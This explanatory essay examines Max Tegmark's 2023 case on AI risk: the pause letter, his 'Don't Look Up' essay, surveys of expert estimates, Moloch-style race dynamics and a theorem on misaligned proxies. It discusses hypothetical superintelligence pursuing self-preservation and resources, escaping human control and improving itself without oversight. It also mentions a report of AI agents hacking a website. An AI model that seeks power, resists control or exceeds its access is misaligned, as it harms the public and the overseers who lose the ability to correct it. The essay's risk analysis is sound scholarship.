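# Max Tegmark's 2023 public case on AI risk: the "Don't Look Up" essay, Moloch and the "suicide race"

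## What did Max Tegmark argue in April 2023, and what had he argued before?

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the author of *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). His main field was cosmology, but by 2022 he also led an MIT group that tries to make AI systems understandable. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to reduce threats to humanity's future, including nuclear war, synthetic biology and AI.

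In spring 2023 Tegmark argued publicly that the companies building the most powerful AI systems should stop for a while. The institute published an open letter in March asking for a six-month pause. On 13 April the Lex Fridman Podcast released an interview with him lasting well over two and a half hours, with about 25 minutes on the letter. On 25 April *Time* published his essay comparing the world's response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*.

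### The case and its terms

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks people can, including AI development. He defines superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level". Including AI development matters because a machine that can do AI research can help build a better machine, which can in turn build a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

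Good was writing about a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human. Tegmark quotes him and adds in brackets that this is "what we now call AGI", which is a little loose, because by Tegmark's own definitions such a machine would be a superintelligence. His version therefore needs a step that Good's did not, which is that AI of roughly human ability is enough to start the process. In support of this step, he argues that as people drop out of the work, each round of improvement could shrink from years to weeks or hours.

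An aligned superintelligence is one whose goals fit with human flourishing. Tegmark says a superintelligence could also be safe if people somehow kept control of it, but that researchers had no trustworthy plan for either alignment or control. His "wisdom race" is the contest between the growing power of a technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. In the essay, that wisdom means regulations, strategies and the technical know-how to align AI.

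Tegmark's case consists of four claims. First, AGI could be as little as five years away, and superintelligence could follow less than a year later. Second, superintelligence could end humanity without being malicious or conscious if it competently pursued the wrong goals, much as people wiped out the West African black rhino without hating rhinos. Third, no company can pause alone, because competition, which he calls Moloch in the interview, pushes each of them onward even when its leaders are afraid. Fourth, the race is a "suicide race" that nobody wins, because whoever reaches superintelligence first loses control of it.

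Someone who accepts all four claims has a strong reason to want everybody to slow down together. There is no hurry without the first claim, and a government that distrusts its rivals has a reason to go faster if it doesn't accept the fourth.

Adam McKay meant his 2021 satirical film *Don't Look Up* as an allegory of climate change. Two astronomers discover a comet that will hit the Earth in about six months and wipe out humanity, but the White House and the morning television hosts don't take them seriously. The US president eventually launches a mission to deflect the comet, then aborts it when a billionaire donor finds trillions of dollars' worth of rare-earth elements in the comet and proposes to break it up and mine it. The plan fails, the comet hits, and a few powerful people escape in a spaceship. In his essay, Tegmark replaces the comet with an asteroid. He opens with a survey figure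 on how many AI researchers saw a real chance of extinction, then goes through thirteen common responses to AI, each reworded as a remark about the asteroid.

### What he had argued before

*Life 3.0* had a more optimistic tone. Tegmark argued that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, provided that wisdom kept up with power. On episode 133 of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he said he wrote the book to get people talking about which future they wanted. He compared society, whose films about the future are nearly all dystopian, to a student who comes to him for career advice and can only list ways to die. He thought both would plan badly.

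In an earlier episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark*, Fridman introduced Tegmark as outspoken about both the long-term existential risks of AI and its exciting possibilities. In 2015, Tegmark made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things without trying to fix them, which led to a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and a first open letter. The Asilomar AI Principles followed in 2017, and more than 5,000 scientists signed them, according to Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. One of the principles is that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources that match the change it could bring. This sets a condition on development but doesn't specify what to do if nobody meets it.

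By the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, published on 1 July 2022, Tegmark clearly thought that nobody was meeting it. He called the path AI had taken "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that systems with these abilities would be harder to build, which would have left more time for safety work, and that people would understand them. Instead, researchers had built them from fairly simple designs by adding more data and computing power. The results were huge, profitable black boxes that "everyone and their uncle" could build. His group at MIT was working on a remedy, which was to train a black box first, then extract what it had learned and put that into a safer system. In one project, the group's software took an hour to work out that planets move in ellipses, using the sort of data Johannes Kepler had puzzled over for four years. This was impressive, but a long way from extracting the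 knowledge in a large language model.

Nothing in the highlights that Wiblin and Harris selected suggests that Tegmark opposed slowing AI down. He wished that progress had been slower, but he doubted that anyone would agree to wait. He told them it was "hard to envision a situation where we as a species decide to stop", even briefly, to work out how to make the systems safe. Less than nine months later, his institute asked for such a stop. His willingness to ask for one had changed more than his view of whether it would help.

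He gave Fridman three reasons for wanting more time:

- AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected.
- Policy had advanced more slowly than expected.
- Technical research on safety had also advanced more slowly than expected.

The *Time* essay gives the same reasons in half a sentence. All three are about relative speed, and a race of that kind can be won by developing wisdom faster or by slowing the growth of power. The book, the conferences and the research at MIT took the first approach. The proposed pause added the second without giving up the first, since the extra time was meant to let safety research and regulation catch up.

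One part of Tegmark's earlier view fits less easily with his 2023 essay. In 2022 much of his worry was about what people would do with AI. He asked listeners to picture their least favourite political leader in charge of the organisation with the best AI, and gradually of the planet, and he stressed that this was not a story about the machine taking over. He also imagined the first company to build AGI capturing the government, as tobacco and oil companies had done, and then using AGI to do whatever its chief executive wanted with the world. In both scenarios a person or company wins the race, however bad the result. The 2023 essay still grants that AGI could bring huge wealth and power to a few individuals, companies and governments, but it focuses on the next stage, in which the machine is the only winner.

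### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week before the letter's date. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

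The institute also proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute agreed, adding that "that point is now".

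Critics and supporters alike tended to exaggerate what the letter asked for. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff explained that the pause would affect only the few organisations able to train something larger than GPT-4, leaving other AI research and all systems already on the market alone. The letter also did not ask for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Tegmark would call for later. Staff suggested using the total computation in a training run to judge whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". They conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

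The letter is also milder than the essay. Its drafters asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation, alongside questions about propaganda and jobs. The word "superintelligence" appears only in a book title in the references, and "extinction" does not appear. Tegmark used both words in the second paragraph of his essay a month later. Institute staff had written the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. They needed wording that a broad group would sign, while Tegmark could speak for himself in *Time*.

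The letter is variously dated 22 March and 29 March. The first is the date on the letter itself, and the second is the Wednesday on which the institute released it, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. The text was under embargo between those dates, but somebody shared it on social media too early. The institute followed the letter with a paper of policy recommendations on 12 April, the day before the Fridman interview came out.

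Sources differ on the number of signatures. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the number at more than 1,800, while the Future of Life Institute's newsletter of the same date gave over 30,000. Fridman said over 50,000 when he introduced Tegmark in April. Later figures are lower than Fridman's. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) and Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) both give "more than 30,000", and the counter on the letter now stands at 31,810.

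The signature counts probably differ because people were counting different things. Pranksters had added fake names to the early list. In Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre, another of the institute's founders, confirmed that the signatures of OpenAI's Sam Altman and of Bill Gates were fake. The institute admitted to "verification challenges" and said it had tightened its process. If names reached the public list only after a check, a newspaper could have counted 1,800 on a day when the institute had received 30,000. If 50,000 was a count of everyone who had filled in the form, later checks could have brought it down to about 31,800, though this is a guess. "More than 30,000" is the figure to use, since the institute has stood by it since 2023.

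### First reactions

The letter divided AI's critics. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described a quarrel among them as well as one between AI's boosters and its sceptics. Some critics thought the institute had asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger from superintelligence for two decades, argued in *Time* for an indefinite halt. Others thought the institute had picked the wrong target. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported complaints that the letter was hype and fearmongering and that it favoured, perhaps by accident, the companies pushing the technology. The linguist Emily Bender, whose paper on the dangers of large language models is the letter's first reference, was among the critics. Reuters found four experts who were unhappy that the institute had cited their work.

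The institute's staff responded to the charge of hype by saying they assumed that AGI was possible and would arrive sooner than many expected, but that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". They also denied ignoring present harms, listing discrimination, misinformation and concentrated power as problems they also worked on. They accepted that not every signatory agreed with the whole letter.

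Politicians and standards bodies responded to the letter, but none of the early responses that Jones (2023) lists in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* was the requested pause. Twelve members of the European Parliament called for a global summit and special rules for the largest models. The heads of three international standards bodies invited industry and civil society to work with them on technical standards, and a US Senate subcommittee discussed the letter at a hearing on AI in defence.

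The essay drew press attention, mostly for its comparison with the film. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, Dupré wrote in Futurism that Tegmark was "pretty stressed out" about AGI and had described a dire future.

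## Is the danger from superintelligence like an approaching asteroid?

The thirteen responses Tegmark quotes fall into four groups. Four are denials that superintelligence is coming, two are claims that it will do no harm, two are objections to talking about it, and five are reasons not to act. Tegmark makes most of the essay's argument in his answers to them.

### "There is no asteroid"

This response represents the view that human-level intelligence can exist only in brains, which Tegmark calls carbon chauvinism. He argues that intelligence is information processing, so it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon does it. "It won't hit us for a long time" represents the view that AGI is decades away, which he answers with recent forecasts. "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" and "The asteroid will almost stop" represent the hope that AI will level off at around human ability. He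 answers with Good's intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI designs better AI, with each round shrinking from years to weeks or hours as people drop out of the work. He argues that somebody will start this loop if they can, because people had already given GPT-4 tasks of this kind, once with the stated aim of destroying humanity. Growth would then continue until it reached the limits of physics, which he puts at about 10³³ times the computing power of the best machines of 2023.

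Many experts doubted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could improve themselves quickly. Tegmark replies that Good never assumed AI's design would stay the same. Humans multiplied their ability to process information by inventing printing, universities and computers, without growing bigger brains. Einstein's brain outdid GPT-4 at physics using much less data and only 12 watts, so Tegmark concludes that far better designs must be possible.

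That is a good reason to think better designs exist, but it doesn't show how fast an AGI would find them. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings, including the first, fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and only physical limits stop the process. If each takes a fifth longer than the one before, progress keeps slowing down, even with no people involved. Which happens depends on whether the AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a summary of a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, covers both possibilities. It adds that even fully automated researchers must run experiments and wait for physical results. Rounds of improvement lasting hours are hard to reconcile with that, though rounds lasting weeks might not be.

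### "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us"

Tegmark's second main argument is that a superintelligence could kill everyone without meaning any harm. Whatever open-ended goal it had, preserving itself and gathering resources would help it reach that goal. If its goals conflicted with ours, it would get its way because it would be smarter, and people would die out as a side effect of a project they might not understand. He imagines a machine that removes the oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting, but thinks the real cause would more likely be something we can't predict, just as the West African black rhino couldn't predict what people would do to it.

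The orangutan in a felled rainforest, which Tegmark also mentions, is a better example of a side effect than the rhino, which poachers killed for its horn. His point about goals has a bigger gap. He suggests that people who find it reassuring that AI can't have goals imagine a heat-seeking missile chasing them. This shows that a machine can pursue something without being conscious, but a missile has one narrow goal, doesn't stockpile fuel, and is finished when it hits. The argument depends on an AI having an open-ended goal, and the missile example gives no reason to expect that.

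AI researchers took the general worry seriously. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 58% of those who saw a similar argument by Stuart Russell thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important problems in the field. They were less sure that AI would seek power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked how likely the best AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below 50%.

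The other response in this group is "We've already taken all necessary precautions". Tegmark answers with a list of things that, according to conventional wisdom, nobody should do with powerful AI:

- teach it to code, which helps it improve itself
- connect it to the internet
- give it a public API, an interface through which anyone's software can use it
- start an arms race

He thought the industry had broken all four rules by April 2023, and it has gone much further since. Google DeepMind's scientists now use AI systems to help design, train and debug the next ones, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A note to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. As for public interfaces, *Large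 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) questioned 241 models from 33 developers through a single commercial service.

Breaking the four rules for more than three years has not set off an intelligence explosion. Tegmark claimed only that each rule kept an obstacle in place, not that breaking them would be enough to cause one. The rule about coding now looks the most important, because AI contributes to AI research by writing code.

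### "Don't talk about the asteroid"

Tegmark thought companies kept quiet about superintelligence because they feared regulation, and researchers did so because they feared for their funding. As an example, he cited a statement in which past and present presidents of the largest AI society endorsed work on a long list of risks that did not include superintelligence.

This complaint was soon out of date. In May 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that by September 2026, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic had publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

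The objection that "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems" has lasted longer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quoted the journalist Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who said some in the AI community felt that focusing on existential risk came at the expense of other issues. The dispute is partly between researchers in AI ethics and researchers in AI safety. Häggström (2024) recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two groups "despise each other", and finds it exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

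In reply, Tegmark lists more than a dozen present or near-term harms, from discrimination and surveillance to cyberattacks and loneliness, and supports more work on all of them. He compares keeping quiet about superintelligence to avoid distracting from these harms to keeping quiet about an approaching asteroid to avoid distracting from climate change. He adds that no other risk will matter if superintelligence kills everyone in the coming decades.

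This shows that both kinds of risk can deserve attention, but the critics' complaint is about limited newspaper space, research money and legislators' time. Individual researchers, at least, seem able to worry about both. In the 2023 survey, which didn't require respondents to divide a budget, Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while the median researcher also gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

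### "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it"

Tegmark also answers arguments for doing nothing that people might make even if they accept the danger. One is "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". He replies that superintelligence could end disease and poverty, but only if it is aligned. Another is "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid". He replies that misanthropes aren't entitled to doom everyone else.

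"Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" stands for the idea that AI would be a worthy successor to humanity. Tegmark objects that the range of possible minds is vast, and that one we arrived at by chance would probably have nothing like human consciousness or compassion. If he is right, even someone who doesn't mind humanity being replaced should want to choose the replacement carefully.

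Tegmark answers the claim that superintelligence is inevitable by saying that not trying to stop it guarantees failure. That is a fair reply, but less than a year earlier he found it hard to imagine humanity choosing to stop. The line "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" parodies the worry about China, and the answer to that worry depends on whether anybody can win the race.

### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

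Tegmark opens with an asteroid that half of all astronomers think has at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He took the number from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two large machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. Three of the questions dealt with catastrophe:

- **Overall impact.** Suppose machines exist that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. How likely is each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. At least a 10% chance came from 48% of respondents, and 25% put it at zero.
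- **Extinction from AI.** How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median was 5%.
- **Loss of control.** How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same outcome? The median was 10%.

Tegmark's "half" must come from either the 48% or the 10% median, and neither quite matches his sentence. One question gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the other two counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The answers are also inconsistent, because the median was higher for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI in any way, which includes losing control. AI Impacts suggests that the higher median could be noise, since different people answered each question, or could arise because a more specific story sounds more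 likely.

In May 2023, Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* named Tegmark among the people repeating a false claim. Sundin recommended a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether half of AI researchers really believe there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all. If the claim rests on the survey question about control, which only 162 people answered, the "half" is about 81 people, or 2% of those AI Impacts had contacted.

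A small sample can still be representative, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended this one in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitations didn't mention risk. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Scientific American had reported suspicions that money from effective altruism, a movement concerned with existential risk, influenced the survey's framing. Grace replied that much of the money went to paying respondents, which reduces bias.

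Her own reservations weaken Tegmark's claim more than the response rate does. Researchers' answers change with the wording of the question, and nobody knows how much of the probability they give is for literal extinction, though she thinks it may be a small part.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported a median estimate of 10% across 241 models, whose answers varied far less than those of human experts. This is probably not independent evidence, since the models learned from text that people wrote about AI risk. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct or nearly so by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts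 to find out why their estimates differ so much. Experts seem to fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that may escape control.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers took part. Grace and colleagues give these figures for both years:

| Year | Question | Number who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
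|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Overall impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | The same, from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 2023 | The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| 2022 | Overall impact "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | not given |
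| 2022 | The same, from loss of control | 162 | 10% | half or more |

In a sample four times the size, the figure stayed at about half on the question about control but fell to 38% on the question about overall impact. Tegmark could safely have written that about half of the researchers who answered one version of the question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

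### Measured odds and guessed odds

Even a better survey would only collect opinions about AI risk, whereas astronomers can measure the risk from asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat asteroids as the one existential risk whose probability can be estimated reliably. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can work out how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI researchers' estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because the researchers have no past cases to count and no reliable theory to calculate from.

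Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%.

Persistent disagreement about AI risk undermines Tegmark's opening comparison to an asteroid. Half of all astronomers might briefly give an asteroid a 10% chance of hitting us, but they would agree after tracking it for longer. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that observations of an asteroid overwhelm whatever view a person started with, whereas estimates of AI risk depend on the framework used. Researchers were about as divided in the second AI Impacts survey as in the first, despite a year of rapid AI progress between them.

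Each side also has a theory of why the other is wrong. Tegmark suspects that experts dismiss superintelligence because big technology companies fund them, or because people are bad at imagining exponential change. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people go into AI because they already believe it will change the world, and that giving a high estimate of the risk shows commitment to the AI safety community. Both theories could be true, but they don't help to estimate the risk.

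Tegmark's defenders can reply that precaution doesn't require a precise number, only a risk that isn't negligible. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives in a population of eight billion. Grace argues that governments act on guesses about the future whatever they do, since they also assume something about a technology's dangers when they rush it. Hickman's *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends the use of such forecasts in policy.

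Narayanan and Kapoor think this reasoning falls into a trap similar to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny, invented probability can justify almost anything if the stakes are high enough. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development because they expect that would make things worse. One of their readers reasonably asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The argument from precaution is strongest for temporary measures with small downsides, so it supports a six-month pause for a few companies much better than an indefinite halt.

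The analogy also leaves out that people are building the AI themselves. That makes the danger easier to prevent than an asteroid strike in one way, because people could choose not to build it, but harder in another, because the builders expect to profit. It also makes the 10% harder to interpret. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A researcher who answered 10% may have been assuming a large safety effort or none at all.

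In the film, the scientists know how to deflect the comet and the politicians get in the way. Tegmark admits that his own field has no trustworthy plan for superintelligence. Asking for more time makes sense if research can produce one, but he is asking politicians for more faith than the film's astronomers did. In September 2026, according to Axios, Hubinger said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

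### The forecasts so far

Tegmark quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that five years was possible. Neither of those dates, 2043 and 2028, has arrived. Other forecasters have moved their estimates closer to Hinton's. Researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave the same odds for 2047. Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus median forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

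The forecast of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence also came from Metaculus. Tegmark took his 10% figure for the danger from a survey of researchers, but he didn't mention that the survey also covered this question. Its median respondent saw only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty. The survey set a higher bar for human-level AI than Tegmark's definition of AGI, so the remaining jump should have looked shorter to respondents.

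Nobody can judge that forecast yet, but by late 2026 there was evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's own progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He and the October report could both be right, because progress can stay at the same pace if AI does more of the work while the problems get harder.

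OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the numbers for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). On their measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

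AI systems that do AI research could produce a bend like this, but so could a backlog of human research. gw (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to later training. Two broader capability indices showed no break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

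By December 2026, AI was clearly helping to build its successors, as in the early part of Tegmark's argument. The later part, in which people drop out and each round of development shrinks to weeks, had not happened at Google, where people were still involved in most code changes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, took that prospect seriously enough to warn against it. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

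## Why would AI companies keep racing if their leaders fear the result?

Kaplan gave his warning as an executive of a company that builds some of the most powerful AI systems. Tegmark explains this sort of contradiction with the word Moloch, which he uses with two meanings. One is a trap in which each competitor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The other is the damage that comes from pursuing a single goal for too long.

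### From "Howl" to the interview

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice children. Allen Ginsberg made him the villain of the second part of his 1955 poem "Howl", where he is the "sphinx of cement and aluminum" that ate up people's imagination. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* points out that some lines, such as "Moloch whose mind is pure machinery", suit modern AI rather well.

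In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) turned the poem into social theory. He took Ginsberg to be answering the question of who keeps the system going if everybody hates it. Alexander's own answer, in the extracts collected in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, is that nobody does, and that picturing the system as a demon makes it easier to see that "the system isn't an agent". Alexander's essay is about what he calls multipolar traps, in which people compete for one thing and any of them can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Once somebody does, the others have to follow or lose, and when everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead any more.

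The episode page of the Lex Fridman Podcast links to Alexander's essay, and Tegmark's examples are similar to Alexander's. When boats overfish, a crew that holds back leaves more fish for the others. Influencers feel they have to use beauty filters because other influencers do. In the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark says no social media company could afford a less creepy algorithm, because it would lose revenue to its competitors.

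Alexander and Tegmark disagree about how to defeat Moloch. Alexander put his hope in a "Gardener", an entity that would optimise for human values, which in practice means an aligned superintelligence. Tegmark thinks nobody knows how to build one safely. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people have fought Moloch before with ordinary tools, including arms control treaties, and cited biologists who paused risky gene editing in the 1970s.

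Tegmark described the people running the AI companies as idealists who see huge potential in AI and are stuck in a race to the bottom. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both acknowledged great risks and said they would want to slow down once things got scary, but commercial pressure was pushing them faster than they liked. An executive who slowed down alone would lose ground to rivals, and shareholders could replace him. Tegmark therefore wanted public pressure on the whole sector, which would give every leader an excuse to stop at the same time.

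### A trap for two companies

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* restates the idea as a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of two people who would both gain by cooperating but don't. In the example below, two AI companies each decide whether to pause or race, and a higher number is better for the company that gets it. The numbers are invented for illustration, and neither Tegmark nor Alexander gives any.

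| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2.5 by racing and 1 by pausing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2.5 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

The leaders' fear doesn't help them, because the numbers already include it. They may dread where the race is going, and that may be exactly why racing together is worth less to them than pausing together. Each would still race, and each could see the outcome coming from the start. (The numbers do assume that falling behind is worse than racing together, which may not hold if the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone.)

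Outside pressure works by changing the payoffs. Suppose a government imposes a fine worth 2 points on any company that races. Racing alone now brings 2 and racing together brings 0.5, so pausing is better whatever the other company does. Both companies pause and get 3 each. But if the government can fine only A, then A pauses and gets 1 while B races and gets 4, which is an argument for putting pressure on every company together.

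A credible promise could also work. If A commits to copying whatever B does, and B can check that A means it, then B gets 3 for pausing and 2.5 for racing, so B pauses. Checking is the hard part, which is presumably why the pause letter called for a stop that outsiders could verify. Private deals of this kind between companies might also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

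The letter included no penalty for ignoring it and no way to check compliance. Elon Musk, who signed it, said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. A player in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say the same thing, wanting everyone to stop but expecting that the others won't.

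### Pursuing one goal for too long

Later in the interview, Tegmark uses Moloch to make a different point, that capitalism is going wrong in exactly the way a superintelligence might, according to a rough transcript of the passage published by Daily Kos. In his account, societies introduced free markets to get things done efficiently, and life improved. The markets then kept optimising for profit until people began to ask why they had cut down half the rainforest. He credits the mathematics behind this to "Dylan" and colleagues, who he says proved that pursuing one goal usually makes things better at first, then worse, and eventually much worse.

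He probably meant Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a machine an incomplete goal. Their assumptions are:

- The person cares about L features of the world, and more of any feature is better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them.
- The machine's goal, the proxy, covers fewer than L of the features. The machine pushes the proxy as high as it will go.
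- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.

Given these assumptions, they prove that whatever the proxy and however the machine pursues it, the person's utility will eventually fall to or below any given level, no matter how low, provided that at least one of the neglected features can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without the last assumption. Under some technical conditions, that assumption holds if there are diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less compared with the resources it takes.

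As a small example of the mechanism, suppose welfare is ln a + ln b, where a is what the market rewards and b is everything it ignores. The two share a budget, so a + b = 10. The proxy includes only a.

| a | b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Raising a from 2 to 5 increases welfare because a was scarce. By a = 8 the whole gain is gone, and welfare falls without limit as b approaches zero, even though the proxy improves at every step. If the law keeps b at 4 or above, the machine stops at a = 6 with welfare of 3.18, which is higher than at the start. The theorem therefore applies only when a neglected feature can fall far enough.

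Tegmark's summary goes a little beyond the theorem, which guarantees that things eventually go badly but not that they improve at first. To guarantee the early improvement, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions: the proxy has to cover the features that matter most at the moment, and the machine mustn't waste resources. Markets may have roughly met both conditions when most people lacked basic goods.

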